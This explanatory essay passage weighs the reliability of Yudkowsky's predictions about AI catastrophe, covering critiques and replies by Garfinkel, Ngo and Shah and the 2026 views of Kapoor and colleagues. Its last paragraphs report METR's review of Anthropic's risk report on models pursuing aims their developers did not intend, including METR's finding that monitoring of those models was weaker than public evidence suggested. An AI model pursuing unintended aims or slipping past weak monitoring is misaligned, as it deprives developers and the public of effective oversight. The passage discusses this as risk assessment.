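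One reader objected that predicting human-level AI by 2020 had not been foolish in 2000, and that Yudkowsky's mistake was to be about 90% sure when 70% would have been reasonable. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected more broadly. He thought that Yudkowsky had been one of the best thinkers in the world on a very hard problem, and that anyone who opens up a new subject will make some bad predictions, since only people who never say anything bold have no failures to list. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but after correcting for that he would still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight.

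Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable credences. Lewis had made a similar distinction when he compared contrarians to venture capitalists. The distinction is useful because Yudkowsky's admirers often treat his best successes, which are in noticing a problem early, as evidence for his estimate of how the problem will end.

Suppose a reader in 2008 trusts three people equally. Yudkowsky and a more hopeful safety researcher each give a 90% chance that experts will come to see alignment as a serious problem, and a sceptic gives 10%. If experts do, the reader's trust in the sceptic should fall from a third to about 5%, and trust in each of the other two should rise to about 47%. The reader still has no reason to prefer Yudkowsky to the hopeful researcher, because both made the same prediction, even if Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe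 is almost certain and the researcher gives it a 10% chance.

Shah and Ngo then disagreed about whether the exact probability of doom matters. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put it at 99.99%. If that were right, AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, so preventing a pandemic that would end humanity would be worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth if AI posed no danger. At 50%, it would be worth half of what it would be worth without that danger. A donor choosing between the two causes therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

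Ngo answered that most decisions are less sensitive to exact credences. A person who is 90% sure of a theory and one who is 45% sure will often recommend the same research. He suggested finding out what people with each outlook would recommend and dividing resources among those recommendations, instead of combining everyone's credences. This suits a researcher choosing what to study. But as Shah pointed out, someone still has to decide how much each outlook gets, and reducing one outlook's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the money.

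Garfinkel later wrote that his post hadn't done enough to support its main claim. He had listed reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's estimates without properly weighing them against reasons to trust them, such as Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject. He also regretted not explaining that he had picked the first examples that came to mind, and said he might drop the one about coherence arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

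### The disagreement in late 2026

Some experts now accept that AI is advancing quickly and still reject most of Yudkowsky's conclusions. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast and call the technology transformative, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

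Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended ones, an AI could speed up parts of research enormously while people remained the bottleneck for the rest. Unlike many of Field's respondents, Kapoor and colleagues must know the arguments, so Yudkowsky's supporters need a different reason to discount their view.

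Outsiders can directly examine the narrower question of whether current systems are already dangerous. Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR reviewed that argument in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR's main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough, and it put less trust in their training or the company's safeguards. If METR is right, the risk could grow as the models improve, and alignment is still unsolved, as Yudkowsky said it would be. But none of this supports a credence near 100% in catastrophe.

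METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an outsider who had studied every published document would have been too reassured about the monitoring.
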